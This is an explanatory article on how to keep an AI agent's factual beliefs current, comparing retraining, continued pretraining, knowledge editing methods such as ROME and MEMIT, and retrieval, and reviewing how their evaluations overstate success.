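# Retrieval or retraining: how to keep an AI agent's beliefs current

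## Where are an AI agent's beliefs kept, and how do they go out of date?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. It might search a company's files, draft a letter and send it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. After that, the weights stay fixed until someone trains or edits the model again.

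Companies change hands, regulators rewrite rules and prices move, so an agent working from last year's facts can pay the wrong supplier or cite a repealed law. The four main remedies are to train a new model, train the old one further, edit its weights directly, or leave the weights alone and have the agent look up current facts.

Suppose Harrow Foods, an invented company, replaces its chief executive, Lind, with Reyes on 3 March. In April, a supplier's agent must notify Harrow that the supplier will not renew their contract, which requires notices to go to Harrow's chief executive. The agent's model finished training before March, so the agent may send the notice to Lind instead of Reyes.

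### Three places for a fact

The name could come from the model's weights. Training on articles that named Lind as head of Harrow Foods changed the weights so that the model gives "Lind" a high probability after the words "the chief executive of Harrow Foods is". The weights don't record which articles did this, or when. The model produces actions the same way it produces answers, by predicting text. To send an email, it writes a line of text that names the tool and fills in its fields, including the recipient's name, and software outside the model carries it out.

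It could also come from the context, the text that the model receives for the current answer or step. That includes the user's instruction, the contract and the results of earlier steps. If the instruction mentions that Reyes took over on 3 March, the model can get the name from there with no change to the weights. The context can hold a lot of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer's page for a current frontier model, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. But the context is temporary, and the next task starts without it unless somebody has saved its contents.

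The last place is an external store, which is any collection outside the weights that the agent can search, such as documents, a database, the web or its own saved notes. The agent can't use a fact in a store until a search brings it into the context. Harrow's press release of 3 March can be in the supplier's files while the notice still goes to Lind, because the agent never searched, or because it searched and found its own note from February. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn of both kinds of failure: a model with a search tool may not recognise that a question depends on the date, and the search may return incomplete results. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe a shift from collections that a model only reads to memory that it also writes and that persists between sessions. An agent with such a memory can itself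 store facts that later go out of date.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 30 April 2026.

A model's training data can run later than the date through which its knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in an edition from 2025, lists both dates for each model and defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data through July 2025 but a reliable cutoff of January 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a training set that ends in July includes only the first few reports of what happened in June. Some models have no gap. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June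 2026 for both dates. Anthropic promises there not to retire the model before September 2027, by which time its weights will be at least fourteen months out of date. Switching to a newer model doesn't always provide newer facts, since Anthropic also lists June 2026 for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

Even an honestly stated cutoff date can be wrong for a particular subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective* cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that fits the model best. To find it, they collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every copy. Perplexity is low when a text is close to what the model would have predicted, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open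 model whose training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, had an effective Wikipedia cutoff in 2019.

Because the training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose recent releases still contain plenty of old material, and the software for removing duplicates had missed copies that differed only slightly. By contrast, models trained on the Pile, an older curated dataset, fitted best to March 2020, the exact date of their Wikipedia copy. The Pile's creators had deliberately included that copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of one such model trained without the repeats, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of each version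 went into training, and older copies often outnumber the newest. The models tested were small, open and from 2023 or before. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the count for those models.

Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop matches Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025, but the decline had begun nearly two years earlier.

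A model's knowledge can end much earlier on some subjects than on others. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for its open model Llama 3.3, and Pęzik and colleagues put it at about October 2023 on news questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter version on dated US financial facts (inflation figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions), and its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. One test used open questions and the other multiple choice, so subject may not explain the whole gap. But a difference of two years is not surprising, because hundreds of articles report a big news story and few repeat a month-end share price. The appointment of a chief executive at a mid-sized food company probably gets coverage closer to that of the share price.

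Asking the model for its cutoff does not help much. Grok-4 gave November 2023, but its developer, xAI, states November 2024, and results from the news questions matched xAI's date. Models also usually state stale facts without warning. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention, it answered from older, less protective US thresholds and gave no hint that the rules might have changed. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

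### Why "belief"?

"Belief" here means whatever the agent answers and acts on as true. "Knowledge" would be the wrong word for "Lind runs Harrow Foods" in April, because by then it is false. Using the word "belief" doesn't imply anything about inner experience, and it doesn't rely on a model's reports about itself, which are poor evidence. In the financial test, GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted towards its score, where chance would give about 27%. Yet it chose an answer worded as "I know this value" for only 38% of the whole set, and Qian and colleagues found it right on 61% of the facts it disclaimed. A belief also need not be a single item inside the model. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the year that models state when asked with the year implied by their grammar, for example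 by whether they continue "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". Putting a different year in the prompt changed the stated year 94.6% of the time and the implied year 1.7% of the time, so a model can have two beliefs about the year, depending on how one asks. The definition also leaves open whether an agent believes a fact that it has merely read in its context.

### Four methods and four jobs

In retraining, the developer trains a new model from scratch on a newer collection of text. This updates everything at once, but it is so expensive that developers rarely do it. In continued pretraining, the developer resumes next-word training of an existing model on newer text, often mixing in some of the old text to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. Knowledge editing is a small, calculated change to the weights that is meant to alter one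 fact or a batch of facts, such as Harrow's chief executive, without affecting the model's other behavior. In retrieval, the agent searches an external store when a question or task arises and places what it finds in the context. The weights do not change, so they still contain "Lind".

The first three are forms of parametric updating, which means changing a model's beliefs by changing its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, is another. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of updating methods, lists retrieval as the only one that works on a model whose weights the user cannot access. GPT-6 Astra is such a model. OpenAI's page lists web search and file search as supported and fine-tuning as not supported. If the supplier's agent in the Harrow case ran on Astra, the supplier could update the agent's beliefs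 only through retrieval until OpenAI released a new model.

The methods also have to handle different kinds of update. Adding a fact, such as Harrow opening a new plant, is the simplest because it displaces nothing. Replacing a fact is harder because the old one is still true of its time. Lind no longer runs Harrow but did in January, and a court or an auditor may ask about that. Correcting an error also replaces an old value, but that value was never true and should not be kept as history. If a database wrongly had Reyes starting on 5 March, the date should be removed, though a log of the mistake may be worth keeping. Deletion involves no new value. If Lind's home address has leaked into the agent's files or its training data, deletion succeeds when the agent can no longer produce the address. Researchers call this unlearning, and Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation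 of Knowledge Editors*, count it as a kind of model editing.

Research on continued pretraining often uses a coarser scheme. Wang and colleagues describe it as dividing world knowledge into time-invariant knowledge, which a model must retain, outdated knowledge, which it must remove, and new knowledge, which it must acquire. Removal is a bad fit for the Harrow case, because a method that removed all outdated knowledge would have erased the answer to the auditor's question.

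### How researchers test an update

The standard measures come from work on knowledge editing, but they apply equally to the other methods. In the notation of Pohl and colleagues, a model is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ the weights. An edit consists of an input x, the model's current answer y, the desired answer a, and a set X of other inputs that mean the same as x. *Reliability* measures whether the updated model answers a to x. *Generality* measures whether it also answers a to the paraphrases in X. *Locality* measures whether it still gives its old answers to unrelated questions, and an unchanged answer counts as a success even if it was wrong.

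Wang and colleagues list a fourth measure, *portability*, which is how well the update carries over to reasoning chains and related facts. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a model updated with the fact that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The model should now also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse, even though the update didn't mention spouses.

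Scores on these measures depend on how the tester marks an answer. CounterFact, a widely used test set, supplies deliberately false facts for the model to learn, so that a "right" answer cannot have come from its original training. Its usual marking scheme counts a success whenever the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Using that scheme on a small open model called GPT-J, Pohl and colleagues scored a weight-editing method called MEMIT at 0.866 and simply putting the new facts before the question at 0.794. When they let the model write freely and searched its text for the right answer, MEMIT scored 0.462 and putting the facts before the question scored 0.511. The new answer can become more probable than the old one while the model still writes something else. Searching the text can also give credit wrongly. One model, prompted to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in",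 wrote about the Italian parliament, and the marking software gave it credit because the word "Rome" appeared later in a sentence about his birth.

For Harrow Foods, a good update has to get five things right.

| What to check | Test | Right result | Standard measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Who is the chief executive of Harrow Foods? | Reyes | Reliability |
| Paraphrase | Who runs Harrow these days? | Reyes | Generality |
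| Implied answer | The chief executive signs for the company. Who signs? | Reyes | Portability |
| Historical answer | Who led Harrow in January? | Lind | None that fits well |
| Action | Send the contract notice. | The notice goes to Reyes | None |

None of the measures covers the January question. Its answer must not change, but a locality test on unrelated facts will not include it because it is closely related to the edit. A method that replaces one name with the other everywhere can pass the first three rows and still wrongly put Reyes in charge two months before Reyes took the job.

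The supplier cares about the last row, which none of the four measures tests because they score only text. An agent may answer "Reyes" when asked who the chief executive is and still fill in the recipient field from an address book that lists Lind. Or it may never consider who the chief executive is, because "send the contract notice" doesn't mention one. A person who reads a wrong answer may catch it, but once the agent has sent the notice to Lind, the deadline may pass before anyone checks.

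## What does further training teach a model, and what does it lose?

If the weights behind the supplier's agent held "Reyes" instead of "Lind", the agent could name the right person without looking anything up. The obvious way to put the name there is to train the model on text that contains it. Retraining from scratch, continued pretraining and fine-tuning all do this with the same training rule, but they start from different weights and use different text.

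### The training rule

During training, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next at each position in a passage. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, wₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Suppose the passage reads "The chief executive of Harrow Foods is Reyes", and "Reyes" is a single token. If the model gave "Reyes" a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6 to the sum, but at 0.5 it would add only 0.7. After each batch of text, the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

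Retraining starts from random weights and uses old and new text together. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning start from a model that has already been trained. Fine-tuning often uses question-answer pairs and computes the loss only on the answers.

Nothing in the formula protects what the model already knows. The weights that produce "Reyes" also help produce many other answers, so a training step that improves one answer can make another worse. Retraining includes the old text, which corrects the damage, but continued pretraining on new text alone leaves it uncorrected, and this is how catastrophic forgetting happens.

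The size of each training step, called the learning rate, matters a good deal. Developers usually raise it at the start of pretraining and then lower it gradually, so by the end the model is learning in tiny steps. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied re-warming, which means raising the rate again to train on new data. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found that re-warming and then lowering the rate increases both learning and forgetting. The length of the warm-up made no visible difference in their tests.

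To limit forgetting, Hou and colleagues used replay, mixing some of the old training text into the new. They report that a small share of replay, combined with re-warming, let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn the new text with almost no loss on the old.

Developers can also limit what an update changes. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one, and the model adds the product of the pair to the large matrix. A number called the rank sets the pair's size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 128 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million. If the update goes wrong, the developer can restore the old model by removing the small matrices.

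### Why one article is rarely enough

Harrow's press release is one short document, and a model that trains on it once will probably still answer "Lind". Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) say in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. They also point to the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" struggle to produce "B is A". A model trained on "the chief executive of Harrow Foods is Reyes" may be unable to name the company Reyes runs.

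Many texts already state a famous fact, but someone has to generate such texts for an obscure one. Yang and colleagues took 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a passage on how each pair or triple of these was related in the source. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on these passages, then asked it questions about the books without giving it the text. Training raised its accuracy by 80% as much as access to the books during the test would have. Simple rephrasing did much worse, because each additional rephrased copy soon added little.

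In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) worked on a scale closer to the Harrow case. They trained Llama-2-7B on 117 news articles about events after its cutoff and asked it four questions about each. Continued pretraining on the articles alone helped only modestly. Adding reworded copies, up to 40 per article, raised accuracy steadily. Mixing four styles (simple, encyclopedic, terse, and question-and-answer) gave the best results.

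They take this as evidence that varied styles teach better than plain paraphrase. But when they left out the question-and-answer style, the other three did about as well as paraphrase alone. They also warn that the generated questions may have resembled the test questions. The evidence for varying the style is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests, though the evidence for rewording at all is much stronger. Paraphrases that Llama-2-7B wrote for itself worked about as well as those from GPT-4o, a far stronger model.

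The steady rise up to 40 copies needn't contradict the quick levelling-off that Yang and colleagues saw, since they generated far more text per document. Rewording has a drawback, though, because the copies that fix a new fact in the weights also add training on a narrow set of subjects. On seven general tasks unrelated to the news, Llama-2-7B's average score improved after a little training, then tended to fall as the number of training tokens grew.

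### Six open models and the news since their cutoffs

The largest recent test of ordinary continued pretraining had more encouraging results. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights: two OLMo2 models, three from the Llama 3 series, and Gemma-3-1B. They trained each model on web pages crawled between its cutoff and mid-2025, taken from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages that software has selected for educational value.

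To test what the models had learned, they used Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. The questions cover January 2020 to June 2025, so some fall before each cutoff and some after. They scored the answers by macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "true", F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when that answer was correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores. A model that always answers "true" gets 50% accuracy on a balanced true/false test but a macro-F1 of only 0.33.

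The six models gained an average of 0.043 on questions about news from after the cutoff. They also gained an average of 0.027 on older news, where one would expect forgetting. Five of the six improved on each set. On the newer questions, OLMo2-7B gained the most, 0.09, and Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.01. Models that had seen less text per weight in their original training tended to gain more, but with six models this could be chance.

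Öncel and colleagues also ran thirteen general tests, including science questions, arithmetic and common sense. Each model's average stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. The main exception was CommonsenseQA, where OLMo2-7B dropped from 0.64 to 0.58. Gemma-3-1B's stable average is less reassuring because the model began at 0.26 on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 0.25, so it couldn't lose much there.

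The recipe takes little compute by the standards of pretraining. For two of the three models compared, a selected 6 billion tokens did as well as a broader 40 billion, and the third, OLMo2-1B, gained only 0.02 from the larger set. Most of the improvement came within the first third of the run. LoRA saved memory but not time, and at a high enough rank it almost matched full training. On newer questions, full training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.484 to 0.540, and LoRA at rank 256 raised it to 0.534.

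An agent runs on a model that has also had instruction and preference training, so an update has to last through those stages. Öncel and colleagues repeated both stages on two models after updating them. The gains from the update persisted through instruction training. Preference training then improved OLMo2-7B's results and slightly worsened Llama-3.1-8B's.

It is hard to tell how much of the headline 0.043 gain is new knowledge. In a check reported in the paper's appendix, Öncel and colleagues wrote further questions from pages published after the last training crawl, so that no training page could report the answers. The models still gained 0.028 on average, almost exactly what they gained on old news. Part of the headline gain therefore probably reflects better background knowledge or better handling of this kind of question. For example, Gemma-3-1B's macro-F1 on newer true/false questions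 rose by 0.11 while its accuracy rose by only 0.04, so much of the macro-F1 gain came from a better balance between "true" and "false" answers.

There is also evidence of real learning. Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.002 on questions from before 2024, 0.027 on the first half of 2024, 0.049 on the second half, and 0.084 on the first half of 2025. A general improvement in test-taking would not obviously produce larger gains on later questions. The same model gained 0.049 on questions that postdate all its training. If those questions are comparable to the ones from the first half of 2025, about 0.035 of the 0.084 gain came from text about the events themselves.

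### Which answers got worse

The paper's averages support the claim in its title, "Knowledge Updates Without Catastrophic Forgetting", but its counts of individual questions support it less well. In the table, "gained" means the share of all questions that a model got wrong before the update and right after it, and "lost" means the reverse.

| Model | Newer news, true/false: gained / lost | Older news, true/false: gained / lost | Older news, multiple choice: gained / lost |
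|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3% / 13.1% | 26.0% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 5.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6% / 15.6% | 20.7% / 13.1% | 2.9% / 4.0% |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5% / 16.7% | 20.0% / 12.3% | 15.1% / 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 10.4% | 8.2% / 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% / 14.2% | 8.2% / 8.5% | 4.8% / 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% / 11.8% | 7.7% / 10.2% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

After further training, OLMo2-7B, the most successful of the six models, corrected about 1,230 of its answers to the 4,875 newer true/false questions, but got about 640 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Across 191 combinations of model, settings and data, Öncel and colleagues found that gains and losses rose together. Each additional right answer gained came with roughly 0.6 lost. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Higher learning rates increased both, and at the highest rates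 the losses caught up with the gains.

These losses can't all be forgotten facts. Before the update, OLMo2-7B scored 54% on the newer true/false questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and it could hardly have known the outcome of events after its cutoff. Many of the 640 answers were probably lucky guesses that came out differently the second time. The older multiple-choice questions are a better test of forgetting, because the model might have known the answers and was less likely to guess correctly among four options. On those questions, two of the six models lost more than they gained.

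The paper's numbers don't quite agree, either. The counts imply that OLMo2-7B's accuracy on older true/false questions rose by 16.7 percentage points, but the accuracy table shows a rise from 62% to 69%. The text reports a net gain on those questions for five models, while the counts show one for four. Individual figures therefore deserve some caution, though the broad pattern appears throughout.

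So the claim holds for averages but not for individual answers. This matters to the supplier because its agent deals with particular companies. An update could teach the agent about Reyes but damage what it knew about the head of another customer, even as every published score went up.

Some lost answers may also be recoverable. Hou and colleagues describe work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still holds the knowledge but no longer uses it for a given task. In that work, freezing the model's lower layers largely prevented the problem.

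### Old pages in new crawls

Öncel and colleagues added no replay data, but they think the web crawls already included it. Only about 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls they used were new. The rest had been crawled before, and often the pages had changed little or not at all. FineWeb's creators remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because removing them everywhere made the data worse. Training on a new crawl therefore repeats much of the old data.

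Much of the earlier research used new data that shared nothing with the old, so nothing reinforced the old knowledge. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with biographies in which replaying old data was crucial to preventing forgetting. Replaying two biographies each for only half the people protected less than spreading the same amount of replay more widely.

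But overlap can't be the whole explanation. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 monthly crawls in chronological order, from May 2013 to July 2024. They too removed duplicates only within each month, so their crawls also overlapped. Without deliberate replay, their models still forgot the older months badly.

The amount of new training is a likely reason for the difference. In their longer runs, Li and colleagues trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on three times as much, 330 billion, from the later months. Öncel and colleagues added 6 billion tokens to models that had already seen at least 2 trillion, an increase of 0.3% or less. They also updated Llama-3.2-3B three times in succession, and its score on pre-2024 news barely changed (0.535 against 0.536), but these were three small updates, whereas Li and colleagues made 113 monthly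 ones. OLMo2's training data is public, so researchers could remove the overlapping pages and test the explanation directly.

Li and colleagues did much better with replay. They devoted half of each month's training to the new crawl, divided the rest equally among the earlier ones, and used a gradually falling learning rate. This nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computing. Techniques that changed only the learning rate or added a penalty for moving the weights did not prevent enough forgetting.

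Replay can also hurt a model's performance. In the same experiments, old data helped on mathematics and on NumPy, a stable programming library, but hurt on PyTorch, which changes quickly. With Harrow Foods, replaying January pages that name Lind could help the model answer the auditor's question about who ran the company then, but also make it more likely to name Lind when asked who runs the company now. Cheng and colleagues traced early effective cutoffs to this kind of leftover text.

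Several newer methods try to replay old text only when the model needs it. *When to Review* (2026) borrows from flashcard software, replaying text sooner if the model is forgetting it and later if the model retains it. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, track which sources the model is forgetting during training and use that to choose what to replay. Their method matched or beat fixed mixtures that they had tuned in advance. Both methods need some old text to replay, or a model that can generate a substitute.

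### The order of the original training data

How easily a model learns a new fact may depend on how it was originally trained. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, generated biographies of invented people whose employers, cities and fields of study changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained small models, of 110 million to 682 million weights, on the same records, either in date order or shuffled. Then they used LoRA to change a fact, such as a person's employer, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one.

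Models that had read the records in date order needed 27–58% fewer steps. In the largest models, with no dates in the text, replacing a fact took 49 steps instead of 118. Zhao and Zhu fit the number of steps with a simple formula:

N = D / (η A ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the weights initially respond to the new fact. A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The predicted and observed numbers of steps correlated at 0.91. D was often about the same for both kinds of model, and the date-ordered models were faster mainly because their first gradients were larger.

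A model trained on records in date order answered questions about the latest records well but those about earlier years badly, which would make it useless to Harrow's auditor. Shuffling the older records and leaving the recent ones in date order solved most of this problem. A model trained this way answered questions about both periods and still needed 16–44% fewer steps than one trained on fully shuffled records.

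Zhao and Zhu also tried a short round of continued pretraining on Gemma-2-9B, an existing model of ordinary size. After training on recent records in date order, its accuracy on current facts in the test rose from 42% to 98%, and later updates took 1.3 times fewer steps than in the original model. Training on the same records in shuffled order made later updates slower than with no extra training. Nobody has shown that these results carry over to frontier models or to real web text, where a page from 2026 may describe 2019.

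### What developers disclose

Li and colleagues describe the usual practice in 2025 as training from scratch on many or all past web crawls together, but any one company may do something different now. The cutoff dates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't show which method they use. For example, Anthropic's two latest Fable models share a cutoff of June 2026, which would fit either further training of one model or two separate runs. The dates also don't show how much old text went into an update, in what order, or which answers got worse.

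Open models are often little better in this respect. Their weights are public, but Öncel and colleagues note that almost all of their developers keep the pretraining text closed, and the developer of the Qwen models doesn't publish a cutoff. OLMo2 is an exception. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes another, and lists what the model's developers replayed: part of the original post-training data, longer worked examples of reasoning, and text generated by the unmodified model. They could replay the original data because the developer of the underlying model, Nemotron 3 Super, had released it. A customer of a closed model who wants to know what an update broke has to keep a list of questions and test both versions on it before the old one is withdrawn.

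## How does knowledge editing change one fact, and why does it fail after many?

Knowledge editing is meant to change just one answer, whereas continued pretraining changes many at once, some for the worse. Software called an editor finds the weights that lead the model to complete "the chief executive of Harrow Foods is" with "Lind". It then calculates a change to those weights that makes the model produce "Reyes" instead.

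### Finding a fact and rewriting it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. One part of each layer ends in a large matrix, W, which editing researchers treat as a memory. Multiplying W by a vector k, the key, gives the vector Wk, the value. If the key stands for Harrow Foods, the value should hold what the model has learned about the company, including who runs it.

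Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject's name in the input so that the model lost the right answer. They then restored the original vectors one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective vector was usually at the last token of the subject, in a middle layer. For Harrow Foods, that token would be "Foods". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this "locate-then-edit" method as the standard one.

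The editor records the key at that token, k∗. By trial and small adjustment, it finds a value v∗ that would make the model answer "Reyes" if W produced it. Then it replaces W with

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The rest measures how much an incoming key resembles k∗. It equals 1 for k∗ itself, so W′ turns k∗ into exactly v∗. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. Including C makes the total change to that sample's outputs as small as possible.

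An example with two-number vectors shows the side effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (1, 1). The gap is (0, 1), and W′ has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The edit works, since W′ turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). But suppose an unrelated company has the key (0.6, 0.8). W returned (0.6, 0.8) for this key, but W′ returns (0.6, 1.4). The key has an overlap of 0.6 with k∗, so its value moves by 0.6 of the gap. The value stays the same only for keys at right angles to k∗, such as (0, 1). A model holds far more facts than W has columns, so the keys can't all be at right angles to each other.

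A better C reduces the damage to common keys but can increase it for keys that the sample seldom contains. Suppose that keys in ordinary text are ten times as strong (in mean square) along (0.6, 0.8) as along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to it. The second number for the common key then moves only from 0.8 to 0.89, but the value for the rare key (0.8, −0.6) moves by 1.18, compared with 0.8 under the plain C. This is only a toy case, but a supplier whose customers are mostly obscure companies has some reason to worry about this effect.

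### Batches and protected directions

ROME was built for one fact at a time. MEMIT, from 2023, edits a batch together and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it looks for the change Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to change, and the second covers a sample of keys whose values should stay the same. The number λ sets the weight of the second sum. Because MEMIT computes all the edits in a batch together, it can balance one edit against another, which ROME can't do.

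AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts Δ to the "null space" of the protected keys, meaning the directions those keys don't use. In the two-number case, protecting (0.6, 0.8) leaves only (0.8, −0.6) free. AlphaEdit can still turn (1, 0) into (1, 1) without changing the protected key's value, but the value for the key (0.8, −0.6) now moves by 1.25. In a real model the protected keys use nearly every direction a little, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if they use it less than some threshold. It also tries to preserve the values for the keys of earlier edits.

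Most editors that followed MEMIT kept its basic step and added a constraint. RECT, for example, limits the size of the weight changes. Among other families of editors, MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change for a requested fact, and WISE puts new facts in added weights.

### Why the early scores were so high

Papers on these editors commonly reported success rates above 95%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the edits also worked in ordinary question answering. They collected 19,249 questions from three public sets and used the ones a model got wrong, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" They edited in the right answer (Horacio Coppola), asked again, and let the model write its own reply. They applied each edit to the original model, so damage from earlier edits could not affect the results.

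Across six editors and three open models, the average score was 95.6% under the usual marking and 38.9% when the models had to answer unaided. The new questions don't explain most of the drop, because making the models answer unaided also lowered the average on ZsRE, an older test set, from 95.6% to 43.8%. Unaided scores varied widely between editors. On Llama 2 7B, they ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the original weights, to 61.1% for FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning.

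The usual scoring method helped the model in several ways. The test question was identical to the one used for the edit. If the model wrote a wrong token, the software replaced it with the correct one before asking for the next, a practice called teacher forcing. The software also cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer and gave partial credit for partly correct replies.

The cut-off made the largest difference in most of the controlled tests. On 3,000 questions put to Llama 3 8B without instructions, ROME scored 95% when the software cut the reply short and 48% when the model continued until it stopped by itself. With instructions before the question, the drop was smaller, from 78% to 56%. One edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered that April Fools' Day "ends at noon on April 2nd". So some of the points were lost because models that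 had learned the fact kept generating text after the answer. A person would still find Röntgen in the first reply, but an agent that copies its output into a recipient field might address the notice to "Reyes Reyes Reyes".

### The word "not"

A model can pass the stricter test and still apply an edit wrongly. Liu and colleagues suspected that an edit makes the model link the new answer to the subject's name, regardless of the words between them. They edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (it was French), then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four test sets, with 2,000 edits each, in batches of 100.

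Llama 3 8B models edited with MEMIT on a set drawn from CounterFact completed "is" with "English" or its equivalent 98.2% of the time, and completed "is not" the same way 69.4% of the time. On ZsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. After edits with sentences of the form "is not English", the models also completed "is" with "English" 81.5% of the time on the CounterFact set.

The location of the edit helps explain this. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" can't depend on later words. The key is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so W′ returns the same new value. Later layers could still take the "not" into account, but nothing in the edit's objective encourages this. In "The chief executive of Harrow Foods in January was", the edited token also comes before the date, so the edited model would probably answer "Reyes" for January too,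 though Liu and colleagues didn't test dates.

In another test, the models had to judge whether the edited sentence was true, and the right answer was always "true". Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT scored 93.4% on direct completion but only 37.3% on this test, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Apparently, many of the edited models still judged the sentence by the old fact, or could use the new one only in the form the edit had trained.

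The paper's title may overstate its findings. On one of the four datasets, Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4–8% of the negated questions, so the failure isn't universal. The main results also include no unedited model for comparison. This matters because a model that still stores the original fact, that Darrieux spoke French, could correctly complete "is not" with "English". All the tests came after 2,000 edits, so they can't distinguish a flaw in each edit from damage that builds up over many edits.

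### Small changes in weak directions

Editing methods work much worse when edits are made one after another. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With FT-M, they answered between 23% and 53% correctly, depending on the model, but kept at most about 20% of their answers to unrelated questions.

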